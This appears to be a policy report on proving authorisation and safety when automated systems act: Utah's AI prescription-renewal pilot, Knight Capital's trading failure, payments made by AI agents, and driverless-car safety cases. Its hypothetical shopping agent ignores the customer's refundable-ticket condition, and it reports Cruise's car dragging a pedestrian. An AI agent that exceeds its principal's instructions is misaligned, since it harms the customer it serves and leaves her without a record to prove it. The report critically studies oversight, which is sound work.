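The AI system must refer the patient to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can also send it back to a doctor.

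The pharmacy database gives independent evidence of what the patient has been taking, but the fourth step relies on her own account. Someone whose kidneys have deteriorated without symptoms can answer every question honestly and still receive a dose that harms her. (An AI prescriber that had to collect signed statements from laboratories and clinics before acting would avoid this, though it would also refuse more people.)

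The AI office considered requiring the patient's medical record, which could contain recent test results or a hospital's note to stop the drug. Its strictest option would have required a free video appointment before any renewal if Doctronic couldn't obtain the record. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the appointment, and note the reason if they decline. If a patient declines both, Doctronic can still renew the prescription, so the default is to renew even without this evidence.

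The office mainly argued that ordinary care often relies on no more information. A Utah pharmacist can already give a 30-day emergency refill using the pharmacy's own file, and doctors in busy clinics approve requests from a queue with little individual review. The office also cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. But it acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine her, and that missing records matter most for the long-term illnesses Doctronic handles. The strict option would have excluded only people who had no accessible record and also refused a free appointment.

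### Who is liable for a bad renewal

The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for operating and monitoring the system and preserves a patient's right to sue. In its terms of service, however, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charged $4 a renewal at launch, so a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. In May, the AI office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals.

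Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Insurance ordinarily helps a patient only after she has proved that the renewal was careless and that it injured her. The logs Doctronic promises to keep of every decision would be valuable evidence, but because the medical-records rule is waived, she may have to sue to see them.

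### From 250 patients to a monthly sample

The signed agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement instead sets the threshold at 250 patients in total, whatever they take. Its drug list has nine classes, so the reported rule would require 2,250 reviews before the system acted alone in all of them. The state can change the plan in writing, and officials may have described a later version or simply a stricter one.

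In April, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety", not just reach 250 patients, before phase two. The agreement lists what to measure in phase one, but sets no passing score for any of the measures: the share of requests the system approves, how often doctors agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Doctronic therefore bears the burden of proof without a published standard of proof, and the state could accept 91% agreement with doctors or insist on 99.9%.

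The monthly sample in phase three could easily miss a rare but serious fault. Suppose the system issues 10,000 renewals in a month, 10 of them dangerous, and doctors check a random 5%. The chance that all 10 fall outside the sample is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Doctors would do better to check every renewal of a blood thinner and very few of vitamin D.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors, who work for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information. A second doctor then reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

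If there were 250 requests, the system would recommend 180 renewals, and the first doctor would hold back about 16 of them. The second doctor would approve roughly 11 of those 16, leaving about 5 that neither doctor thought the evidence supported.

The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, and one approval was enough. If two doctors reviewed every case and each independently objected to 9%, at least one would approve 99.2% of renewals, but both would approve only 82.8%. Counting every objection as an error would be too harsh, though, because doctors disagree about borderline cases. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the system had collected. If the chatbot missed a recent hospital stay, both doctors could wrongly approve the renewal.

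The system referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor. Doctors thought 69% of these referrals were right and 31% were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The overcautious referrals make up nearly 9% of all requests, so approving more could make renewals significantly more convenient. But evidence gathered before such a change may not apply to cases near the new boundary.

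About three months after launch, the AI office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found some weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. This is mildly reassuring, but a doctor was approving every renewal, so the lack of incidents can't show how safe the system would be without doctors. The office has since begun an independent review.

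### How little 250 cases can prove

Even if doctors had found no errors among the first 250 patients, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% by the rule of three, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. If they also found none among the next 1,000 patients, in the second phase, the limit would fall to about 0.24%, provided the software hadn't changed.

These limits apply to the average patient, and the drugs on the list differ widely. If 250 patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, there would be little more than one patient per drug. If 12 of the patients take blood thinners and the system makes no mistakes with those 12, its error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 22%. Counting renewals per class, as in the press version, would help.

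Before the pilot, the main evidence was a study by Doctronic of 500 urgent-care video visits. The company's founders are among the study's authors. The system's treatment plan matched the doctor's in all but 4 cases (99.2%). With so few disagreements, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results convinced the founders their system could handle renewals and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

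The study's test of agreement was also loose. The system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 18% of cases the plans matched although the diagnoses did not. Such a mismatch can be harmless, since two different viral infections may both be treated with rest and fluids. But it suggests that in many of the cases, almost any sensible plan would have matched.

Urgent care involves diagnosing what is wrong with the patient today, whereas renewing a prescription requires noticing when a drug that was right last year has become wrong, perhaps because the patient has a new illness or has started a second drug.

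Agreement with doctors is also a poor measure when nearly every request deserves approval. Suppose 10,000 people ask for renewals and 200 of them should not get one. A program that approves everybody would agree with a perfect doctor 98% of the time, yet it would wrongly approve all 200. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in a letter to the chair of Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use.

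### What a better trial would measure

A better trial would start by measuring how many unsafe renewals the system stops. Researchers could give it several hundred realistic cases with a hidden danger, such as a new drug that interacts with the old one, and include enough cases for each risky class. If the system caught the danger in all of 300 cases, its miss rate on similar cases would probably be below 1%. Actors playing patients who forget things or describe symptoms vaguely would make the test harder and more realistic.

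For real patients, independent doctors should decide before seeing the system's answer, using the full medical record and a conversation with the patient. This would test whether the chatbot had collected the right information, which Doctronic's current reviews mostly can't do. It would also reduce the tendency to follow a machine's answer, which researchers found among clinicians.

Neither test measures whether patients do better. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign patients to the automated service or to ordinary renewal, then count missed doses, drug injuries and hospital admissions. If 1% of patients normally suffer a serious drug injury within six months, the trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. That's a large trial for one state, but feasible for a service that hopes to operate nationally. The state should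 also publish the passing scores before the results come in, because people will otherwise be tempted to accept whatever the system scored.

### The medical board's call for a halt

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it was running. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. In Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, recalled being told, in effect, that the board had no say.

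The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, also warned of serious risks to patients and doctors if AI works without a doctor's input. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the doctor has to work out whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's chatbot does ask about new symptoms, so the disagreement is over how well it interprets the answers.

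The Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot, because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later stages, when reviews will happen after the renewals and then cover only a sample. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

In its May memorandum, the AI office also accepted some criticisms from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Before renewing three named blood thinners, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding, possible symptoms of a brain bleed, newly started painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned invasive procedures. A "yes" to any of these would send the patient to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would also need current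 laboratory results and regular visits. These proposals would add other evidence about each patient to the patient's own answers, which were most of what the original agreement required.

### Missed medicine and the value of a doctor's two minutes

Refusing or delaying a renewal can also kill. The AI office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. A patient whose blood thinner isn't renewed may have a stroke, so blocking the renewal whenever there is any doubt isn't safe either.

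Only some of those deaths are related to renewals. People also stop taking drugs because they forget or dislike the side effects. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, in which he includes being unable to afford the drug. Taken at face value, that is 37,500 deaths a year nationally and roughly 375 in Utah, which has about 1% of the country's population. Doctronic could prevent only the deaths in which an expired prescription was the obstacle and no clinic or pharmacist would have helped in time. The AI office said in the spring that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

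Even if the benefit is large, most of it comes from letting people request renewals online at any hour. Patients already get much of that in phase one, when a doctor approves each request. Removing the doctor saves waiting time and the doctor's labour. If a review takes two minutes, 100,000 renewals need about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time doctors. At an error rate of 1.2%, doctors who caught every mistake would spend under three hours on reviews per mistake prevented, which is clearly worthwhile. If only one renewal in 10,000 is wrong, they would spend more than 300 hours per mistake, and their time would probably do more good elsewhere. The case for removing doctors from the process therefore depends on the error rate, which nobody has yet measured well.

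Utah is already using the same method for other tasks. In October 2026 it announced three more pilots. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the wider programme will include outside evaluators. One company, August AI, will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Another, Nolla Health, will use photographs of adults' faces to write first prescriptions for certain acne creams. Acne is a relatively safe place to start, but a system choosing a new drug has no earlier doctor's decision to rely on.

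### The FDA and the usual route for a medical device

A state can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, told Politico in January that the matter was outside its remit. By July it had signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

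The maker of a new kind of diagnostic device normally has to produce its evidence before selling the device. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist interpreting them. Its developer had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the results with those of an expert reading centre. To meet targets set in advance, the device had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved about 87% and 90%. These percentages are lower than Doctronic's 99.2%, but they are much better evidence because the trial tested the actual task against an independent standard.

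FDA clearance often doesn't require a new clinical trial. Most devices that need clearance get it by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A full review would have delayed a service that may help people who can't get an appointment.

Some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must make its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains these statutory conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. Doctronic could argue that its system meets them in phase one, when a doctor receives each recommendation and can reject it, although the chatbot also deals directly with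 patients. That argument fails in phase two, because the prescription reaches the pharmacy before any doctor has seen it.

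## Payments and trades: who proves that an order was authorised

American stockbrokers have to check every order before it takes effect, which Utah plans to stop doing. Their software can send thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one, so other software has to do the checking. The rule requiring these checks was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in a morning. Payment law mostly lets payments go through first and determines afterwards who has to prove that the customer authorised them. That is harder to determine when an AI agent placed the order.

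### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, traced Knight's loss to one server that a technician had missed. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had written new code for its order router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that opened on 1 August 2012. The router takes a customer's order (the "parent") and splits it into smaller "child" orders for different trading venues.

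The router still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, which was safe only if the new code replaced the old on all eight of the router's servers. In the last days of July a technician failed to copy it to one of them, and nobody checked whether the copy was complete.

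On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could not detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about eight o'clock, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Power Peg then started running on those servers too.

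Knight bore most of the loss, but some fell on other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors traded at distorted prices, some at a gain and some at a loss. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

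### What the market access rule requires

The rule, numbered 15c3-5, dates from the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, including one that lets customers trade through its connection. The broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to block two kinds of order before they reach the market:

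- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range, singly or over a short period, or because they seem to be duplicates.

The burden for each order therefore falls on whoever wants to send it. An order that breaches a limit is blocked by default, and nobody has to show that it was a mistake. However, the broker sets most of the limits itself. It must keep a written description of its controls and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. If the SEC thinks the controls were inadequate, it has to prove that afterwards.

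Knight had limits, but none of them could stop these orders. Most of its checks examined orders before they entered the router, and the 212 customer orders were valid. The fault arose later, inside the router.

A limit on the size of a single order wouldn't have helped either. The trades averaged about 99 shares each (397 million shares across 4 million trades), which no sensible limit would block. The orders looked wrong only in total, which is why the rule also covers duplicates and orders over a short period. Knight had a control on prices, but it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that customers placed before the market opened, and all 212 were orders of this kind.

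The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a limit of $2 million. If the final positions of $6.65 billion built up evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have triggered within the first second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed positions but not limits, and that lagged when trading was heavy.

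Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The SEC found that Knight had mainly confirmed that its existing controls worked and hadn't considered what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill. It fixed the cause of that loss but didn't look more widely. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certificate, which because of a drafting error stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. He didn't notice the error, so his signature, like that of a medical director who hasn't read the file, was poor evidence that the controls complied.

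### Within limits but not intended

Even a working limit proves only that an order is within the limit, not that the customer authorised it. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares of a company at $20, and the broker's limit is $100,000 per order. By mistake, the software orders 1,000 shares of another company at $21. The order is worth $21,000, so it passes. Lowering the limit to $20,500 would catch this mistake, but it would also block every customer who wants to spend $30,000.

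To catch the mistake without blocking good orders, the broker has to compare the order with the customer's instruction. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. If a customer asks for 500 shares, the child orders should never buy more than 500 in total. A program can check that without any information about the market, and Power Peg itself had once done so.

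A matching check shows that the customer intended the order, but not that the order is wise. She may have picked a terrible company, and a broker that only carries out her orders usually doesn't have to stop her. A limit check requires only a number chosen in advance, while a matching check requires a reliable record of what the customer asked for. In a brokerage that record is the parent order, but when someone asks an AI agent to buy her a plane ticket, the only record may be a chat.

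### Who has to prove that a payment was authorised

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a dispute over a consumer's liability for a transfer reaches court, the Act requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorised. If it can't, the customer loses at most $50 if she reports the problem within two business days and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more only on later transfers, if she misses a 60-day deadline for reporting an unauthorised transfer on her statement. For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act also puts the burden of proof on the issuer and caps the customer's loss at $50.

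Without these rules, a customer who denies making a withdrawal would have to prove a negative, as the sub-postmasters had to, while the bank held the logs.

European law is more explicit about what counts as proof. Under the current Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a provider whose customer denies authorising a payment must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. A record that her card or banking app was used doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised the payment. The provider also has to refund her by the end of the next business day unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The customer therefore has the money during the dispute, whereas a nursing home patient has to pay for her own care during an appeal.

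A new Payment Services Regulation will replace most of these rules. The EU's member states adopted their position in late October 2026, and the European Parliament planned to vote on 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). If the EU publishes the law in early 2027, the main refund rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. Banks will also have to refund customers who paid a fraudster posing as the bank. To refuse a refund, a bank will have to prove that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026).

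The agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, contains two further provisions that matter for AI agents. A payment isn't authorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent. Banks must also let customers set a maximum amount, per payment or over a period, and must refuse any order that exceeds it. If a customer raises her limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours unless she has changed or opted out of the delay. The limit is close to a household version of the market access rule and has the same weakness, because a fraudulent or mistaken payment below the limit still goes through.

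### The exception for someone you gave your card to

American customers lose most of their protection when they give someone else the means of paying. Under the 1978 Act, as quoted in the National Law Review, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone else initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave "the card, code, or other means of access", until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

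Suppose a woman lends her brother her debit card and asks him to withdraw $50, but he takes $300. She is liable for the whole amount, even if she can prove what she told him. The bank still has the burden of proof, but it has to prove only that she gave him the card and hadn't revoked his access, which is much easier than proving she agreed to $300.

Sources disagree on whether the exception covers payments made by an AI agent. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats it as largely settled that the customer is responsible whether she gave her credentials to a human or to an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, writes that the existing rules have "an uncertain application" to such payments. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) found no guidance on AI agents, as of November, from the Consumer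 Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the Act. Chargeflow sells software to shops that contest disputed charges, but its finding is consistent with the bankers' uncertainty.

The exception applies only to a "person", which the CFPB's Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, so the customer could argue that it does not cover software. This argument is of limited help to her, because the main definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is merely her tool, she initiated the payment herself, so it was not unauthorised. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, that company is an organisation, and the exception applies if she gave it the means of access, which she probably did.

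She has a better argument if she never gave the company her card details. Many of the new services issue the agent a token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions. The CFPB defines an "access device" as a means of access that "may be used by the consumer" to initiate transfers. A token that only the agent's provider can use doesn't obviously fit this definition, so the customer could argue that she furnished no access device and the exception doesn't apply. The bank would reply that she approved the token knowing what it was for. Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome would depend partly on a technical choice that the customer knew nothing about.

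She could also claim that the purchase was an "error", which banks must investigate and correct. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may end up insuring agents' mistakes, because errors include an "incorrect" transfer. But if a shop charges $480 and the bank sends the shop $480, the transfer is correct even when the customer wanted something else.

The exception made sense in 1978, because a woman who lent her brother a card could judge whether he was trustworthy, while the bank had no idea what she had asked him to do. The bank knows just as little about what she tells an AI agent to do, but she can't judge the agent nearly as well. Chargeflow reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the CFPB to change Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected.

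PSD2 has no equivalent exception, although a customer who is grossly negligent with her credentials can lose her protection. In July 2026 the Treasury asked whether Britain's rules on consent and liability need to change for payments by agents. It had published no response by mid-November.

### How a signed mandate works

A bank would be less dependent on guesswork if it could see what the customer had asked for. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide such a record, and in April 2026 it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. The record takes the form of mandates, digital documents that state what the customer authorised and carry a cryptographic signature. In the first public version, a purchase with the customer present worked roughly like this:

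1. The agent finds a product, and the shop signs an offer that fixes the items, the price and the terms.
2. The customer sees the offer on her phone and approves it, for example with her fingerprint.
3. The phone signs the offer with a private key, a secret number stored on the device.
4. The agent passes the signed offer to the shop. The bank and the card network receive a separate payment mandate, which also tells them that an AI agent took part.
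5. In a dispute, anyone with the matching public key can check that the phone signed exactly these terms. If somebody has changed $480 to $580, the check fails.

If the customer won't be there when the agent buys, she signs a mandate in advance with conditions such as the kind of product, a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent must then find something that meets them. Matching the purchase to the signed mandate is like matching orders to their parent order, the check that Knight lacked. AP2 was still in development in November 2026, when Chargeflow wrote that its current form had separate checkout and payment mandates and supported purchases made in the customer's absence.

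A signature shows that someone with access to the customer's phone approved the terms, but not that she read them or that they include everything she wanted. In AP2's first version, the agent drafted the description of what she was looking for and she confirmed it. If the agent left out a condition and she didn't notice, her signature becomes evidence against her.

The card networks have built similar tools:

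| Scheme | What it establishes | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is at the checkout | Available to shops and developers |
| Visa Payment Passkeys | That a verified customer approved the payment | Used in Visa's agent programme |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Who the customer is, what she asked for and what the agent did | Open specification, on its way to the FIDO Alliance |
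| EMVCo's agentic payments framework | What the customer authorised, in a format common to all networks | Draft; comments closed in September |

Visa claims that its passkeys keep the customer fully in control by tying each payment to a verified user and "their explicit instruction". That is plausible if the customer approves each purchase, as buyers must with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the US on 13 November. It is less plausible if an agent shops while she is asleep, because a passkey can't show whether the agent understood her instruction.

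According to Chargeflow's summary of the October 2026 edition of Visa's rules, a company that runs a shopping agent must verify the customer's identity, obtain her consent, put an expiry date on her instructions and use only the criteria she set. It must also keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Yet the same rules make her, as the cardholder, responsible for anything the company does, even if it ignores her criteria. Visa has added no new procedure for settling the resulting disputes.

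A bank can't use Visa's rules to remove protection that a statute gives its customers. Consumers can't waive their rights under the 1978 Act, and contract terms that increase a consumer's burden of proof are void under the European text. Visa's rules matter most where the statute gives no clear protection, as when an agent exceeds its instructions.

### A non-refundable ticket for $480

A woman tells her AI agent to buy a refundable ticket to Chicago for less than $500. The agent buys a non-refundable one for $480 with her debit card. Two weeks later her trip is cancelled, and the airline refuses to give the money back.

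The bank can prove that it received an authenticated request for $480, within her $500 limit and through an agent she had approved. The airline can prove that it showed the agent the words "non-refundable" and that the agent accepted the fare. Her complaint could still be true, because neither the bank nor the airline ever saw her instruction. The company that runs the agent did see it, so unless she has kept a copy of the chat, the only record that can prove her case belongs to the company she is complaining about.

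A signed mandate could settle the matter, but the result depends on what it contains:

| What she signed | What it proves | Who probably bears the $480 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing about her instruction | The customer, unless the chat survives and she can get it |
| A mandate for a ticket to Chicago under $500 | The agent kept to the signed terms | The customer, unless the chat shows that the agent left out a condition |
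| A mandate that also requires a refundable fare | The agent broke the signed terms | The agent's provider, if its contract allows the claim |
| The airline's offer, marked non-refundable | She approved this ticket | The customer |

AP2's first version included an optional field for requiring refundable goods, so the third row is technically possible. However, the agent would usually be the one filling in that field.

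If she asks the bank for a refund, she will probably lose. The bank can rely on the exception for someone she gave the means of access to, and argue that she received a benefit, a seat on a plane. With a credit card, the outcome would depend on whether the agent had at least apparent authority, meaning that it reasonably looked authorised to the airline. It probably did, since it had valid payment details and made an ordinary request.

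In Europe the bank would have to prove more, but it would still have the better case. She consented to the agent paying an airline up to $500, and it paid an airline $480. The refund terms are part of the sale, not the payment. If the agent had paid $620, she would have a much stronger argument that she never consented, and a limit set at the bank should have blocked the payment.

The airline is also in a strong position. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. An American cancellation rule may help her if she reads the confirmation promptly, but not if two weeks have passed. For flights at least a week away, airlines must either let customers cancel without charge within 24 hours of booking or hold the fare for that long without payment.

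That leaves the agent's provider, and Goodwin considers disputes between users and these platforms the real legal risk. Like any ordinary claimant, the customer has to prove what she asked for, that the provider broke its contract or was careless, and that she lost money as a result. The provider's terms of service may cap the claim, as Doctronic's did. If nobody can produce the instruction, she bears the loss, and few people would hire a lawyer to demand the logs over $480.

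The provider could not show that the agent saved her money just by pointing to the lower ticket price. Suppose the cheapest refundable ticket cost $495, and there was a 20% chance that she would have to cancel. The refundable ticket would cost her 0.8 × $495 = $396 on average, because she would get her money back if she cancelled. The non-refundable ticket costs $480 whether or not she travels, so it would cost her $84 more on average despite being $15 cheaper to buy. If no refundable ticket was available under $500, the agent should have bought nothing and asked her.

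Where the law is unclear, the provider should bear the loss unless it can produce a signed mandate that matches the purchase. The bank should not bear it, because it had no way of detecting the mistake. The provider, unlike the customer, can create the record and inspect the agent, and it can check the fare against her conditions before it pays, at almost no cost. A signed mandate would also protect honest providers from customers who change their plans and then falsely claim that they had asked for a refundable ticket.

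Providers would have an incentive to write mandates so broad that every purchase matches. A customer who signs "any flight under $500" has authorised a 4 a.m. departure with two changes. But narrow mandates require more questions, and people who face too many questions stop reading them.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would leave this choice to the customer. When she first used an agent, she would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria she sets (such as a price above some amount), or none. The agent would have to show her the main terms before each confirmation, so if she chose to confirm every contract, she should see that the ticket is non-refundable before she agrees. The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, and it would apply only a year after entering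 into force.

An automatic check also needs terms that a computer can compare. Some airlines sell fares that return a voucher instead of cash, or that refund the price minus a $100 fee. A mandate that specifies only "refundable: yes" doesn't settle whether either fare qualifies, so the agent should ask.

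## Driverless vehicles: evidence before the permit and a check before each manoeuvre

A wrong manoeuvre by a driverless car can kill someone within seconds, so California and Britain require system-level justification, in which a company must justify its vehicles before it sells rides in them. Engineers can also build in a check on each command the software gives while the car is moving, which provides some action-level justification.

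### How a safety case works

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products from Underwriters Laboratories, asks the developer to argue, in a safety case, that its product is safe for a given use in a given environment. For a driverless taxi, part of the case might run like this:

- Claim: the taxi avoids pedestrians at crossings, by day and night, in the district it serves.
- Argument: it will do so if it detects them early enough, predicts where they will walk and brakes in time. Each of these becomes a smaller claim.
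- Evidence: brake tests on wet and dry roads support the claim about braking, and recordings from real streets support the claim about detection.
- Challenge: a reviewer looks for a reason why the claim could be false, such as a pedestrian who has fallen and is lying on the road. The developer then has to produce more evidence or narrow the claim.

Developers often draw the case as a tree. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) describes a notation for these trees in which claims appear as "goals", arguments as "strategies" and evidence as "solutions". In another method, eliminative argumentation, developers build the whole case around reasons to doubt its claims, and a claim gains support only as they eliminate those reasons.

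UL 4600 specifies what evidence some claims need, though it doesn't tell a developer how to design or test a vehicle. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that a draft of the standard required at least two figures to support the claim that a vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough: how often the software misses a real object, and how often it reports one that isn't there. A reviewer needs both, because a developer can improve one by making the other worse. Software that reacts to every shadow will miss few pedestrians, but it will also make the vehicle brake hard for no reason, and the car behind may hit it.

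*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that the standard also attaches measurable indicators to parts of the case. If the company assumes that a taxi brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, but the fleet brakes hard once every 200, that part of the case has failed and the company has to revise it.

The main weakness is that the company writes its own safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 leaves the author of the case to define what "safe" means, though the standard supplies long lists of unusual situations to consider. If the developer overlooks a hazard, the case will omit it and still look complete. The method therefore depends on the case being challenged by someone who sees all the evidence.

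### What Cruise showed the regulators

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, needed permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits the vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger services. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC approved a larger service in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), finding that Cruise had satisfied the existing requirements. The city had asked the CPUC to make driverless vehicles meet safety requirements before the service expanded, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Weeks after the approval, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet following two incidents, including a collision with a fire engine, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended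 in California*.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes a collision at about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, in which another vehicle struck a pedestrian in a crossing and threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph before it stopped again.

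Representatives of Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. By the DMV's account, the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed the DMV's account of the meeting, telling CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the full video several times. The Highway Patrol supported the DMV.

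The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. On safety, the order said only that the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. The DMV didn't try to show that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, and couldn't have done so from a single collision. But the car's software initiated the second movement, which dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, and the other cars presumably ran much the same software, so they might well have done the same thing. If a human driver had done it, the DMV would have learned little about other drivers.

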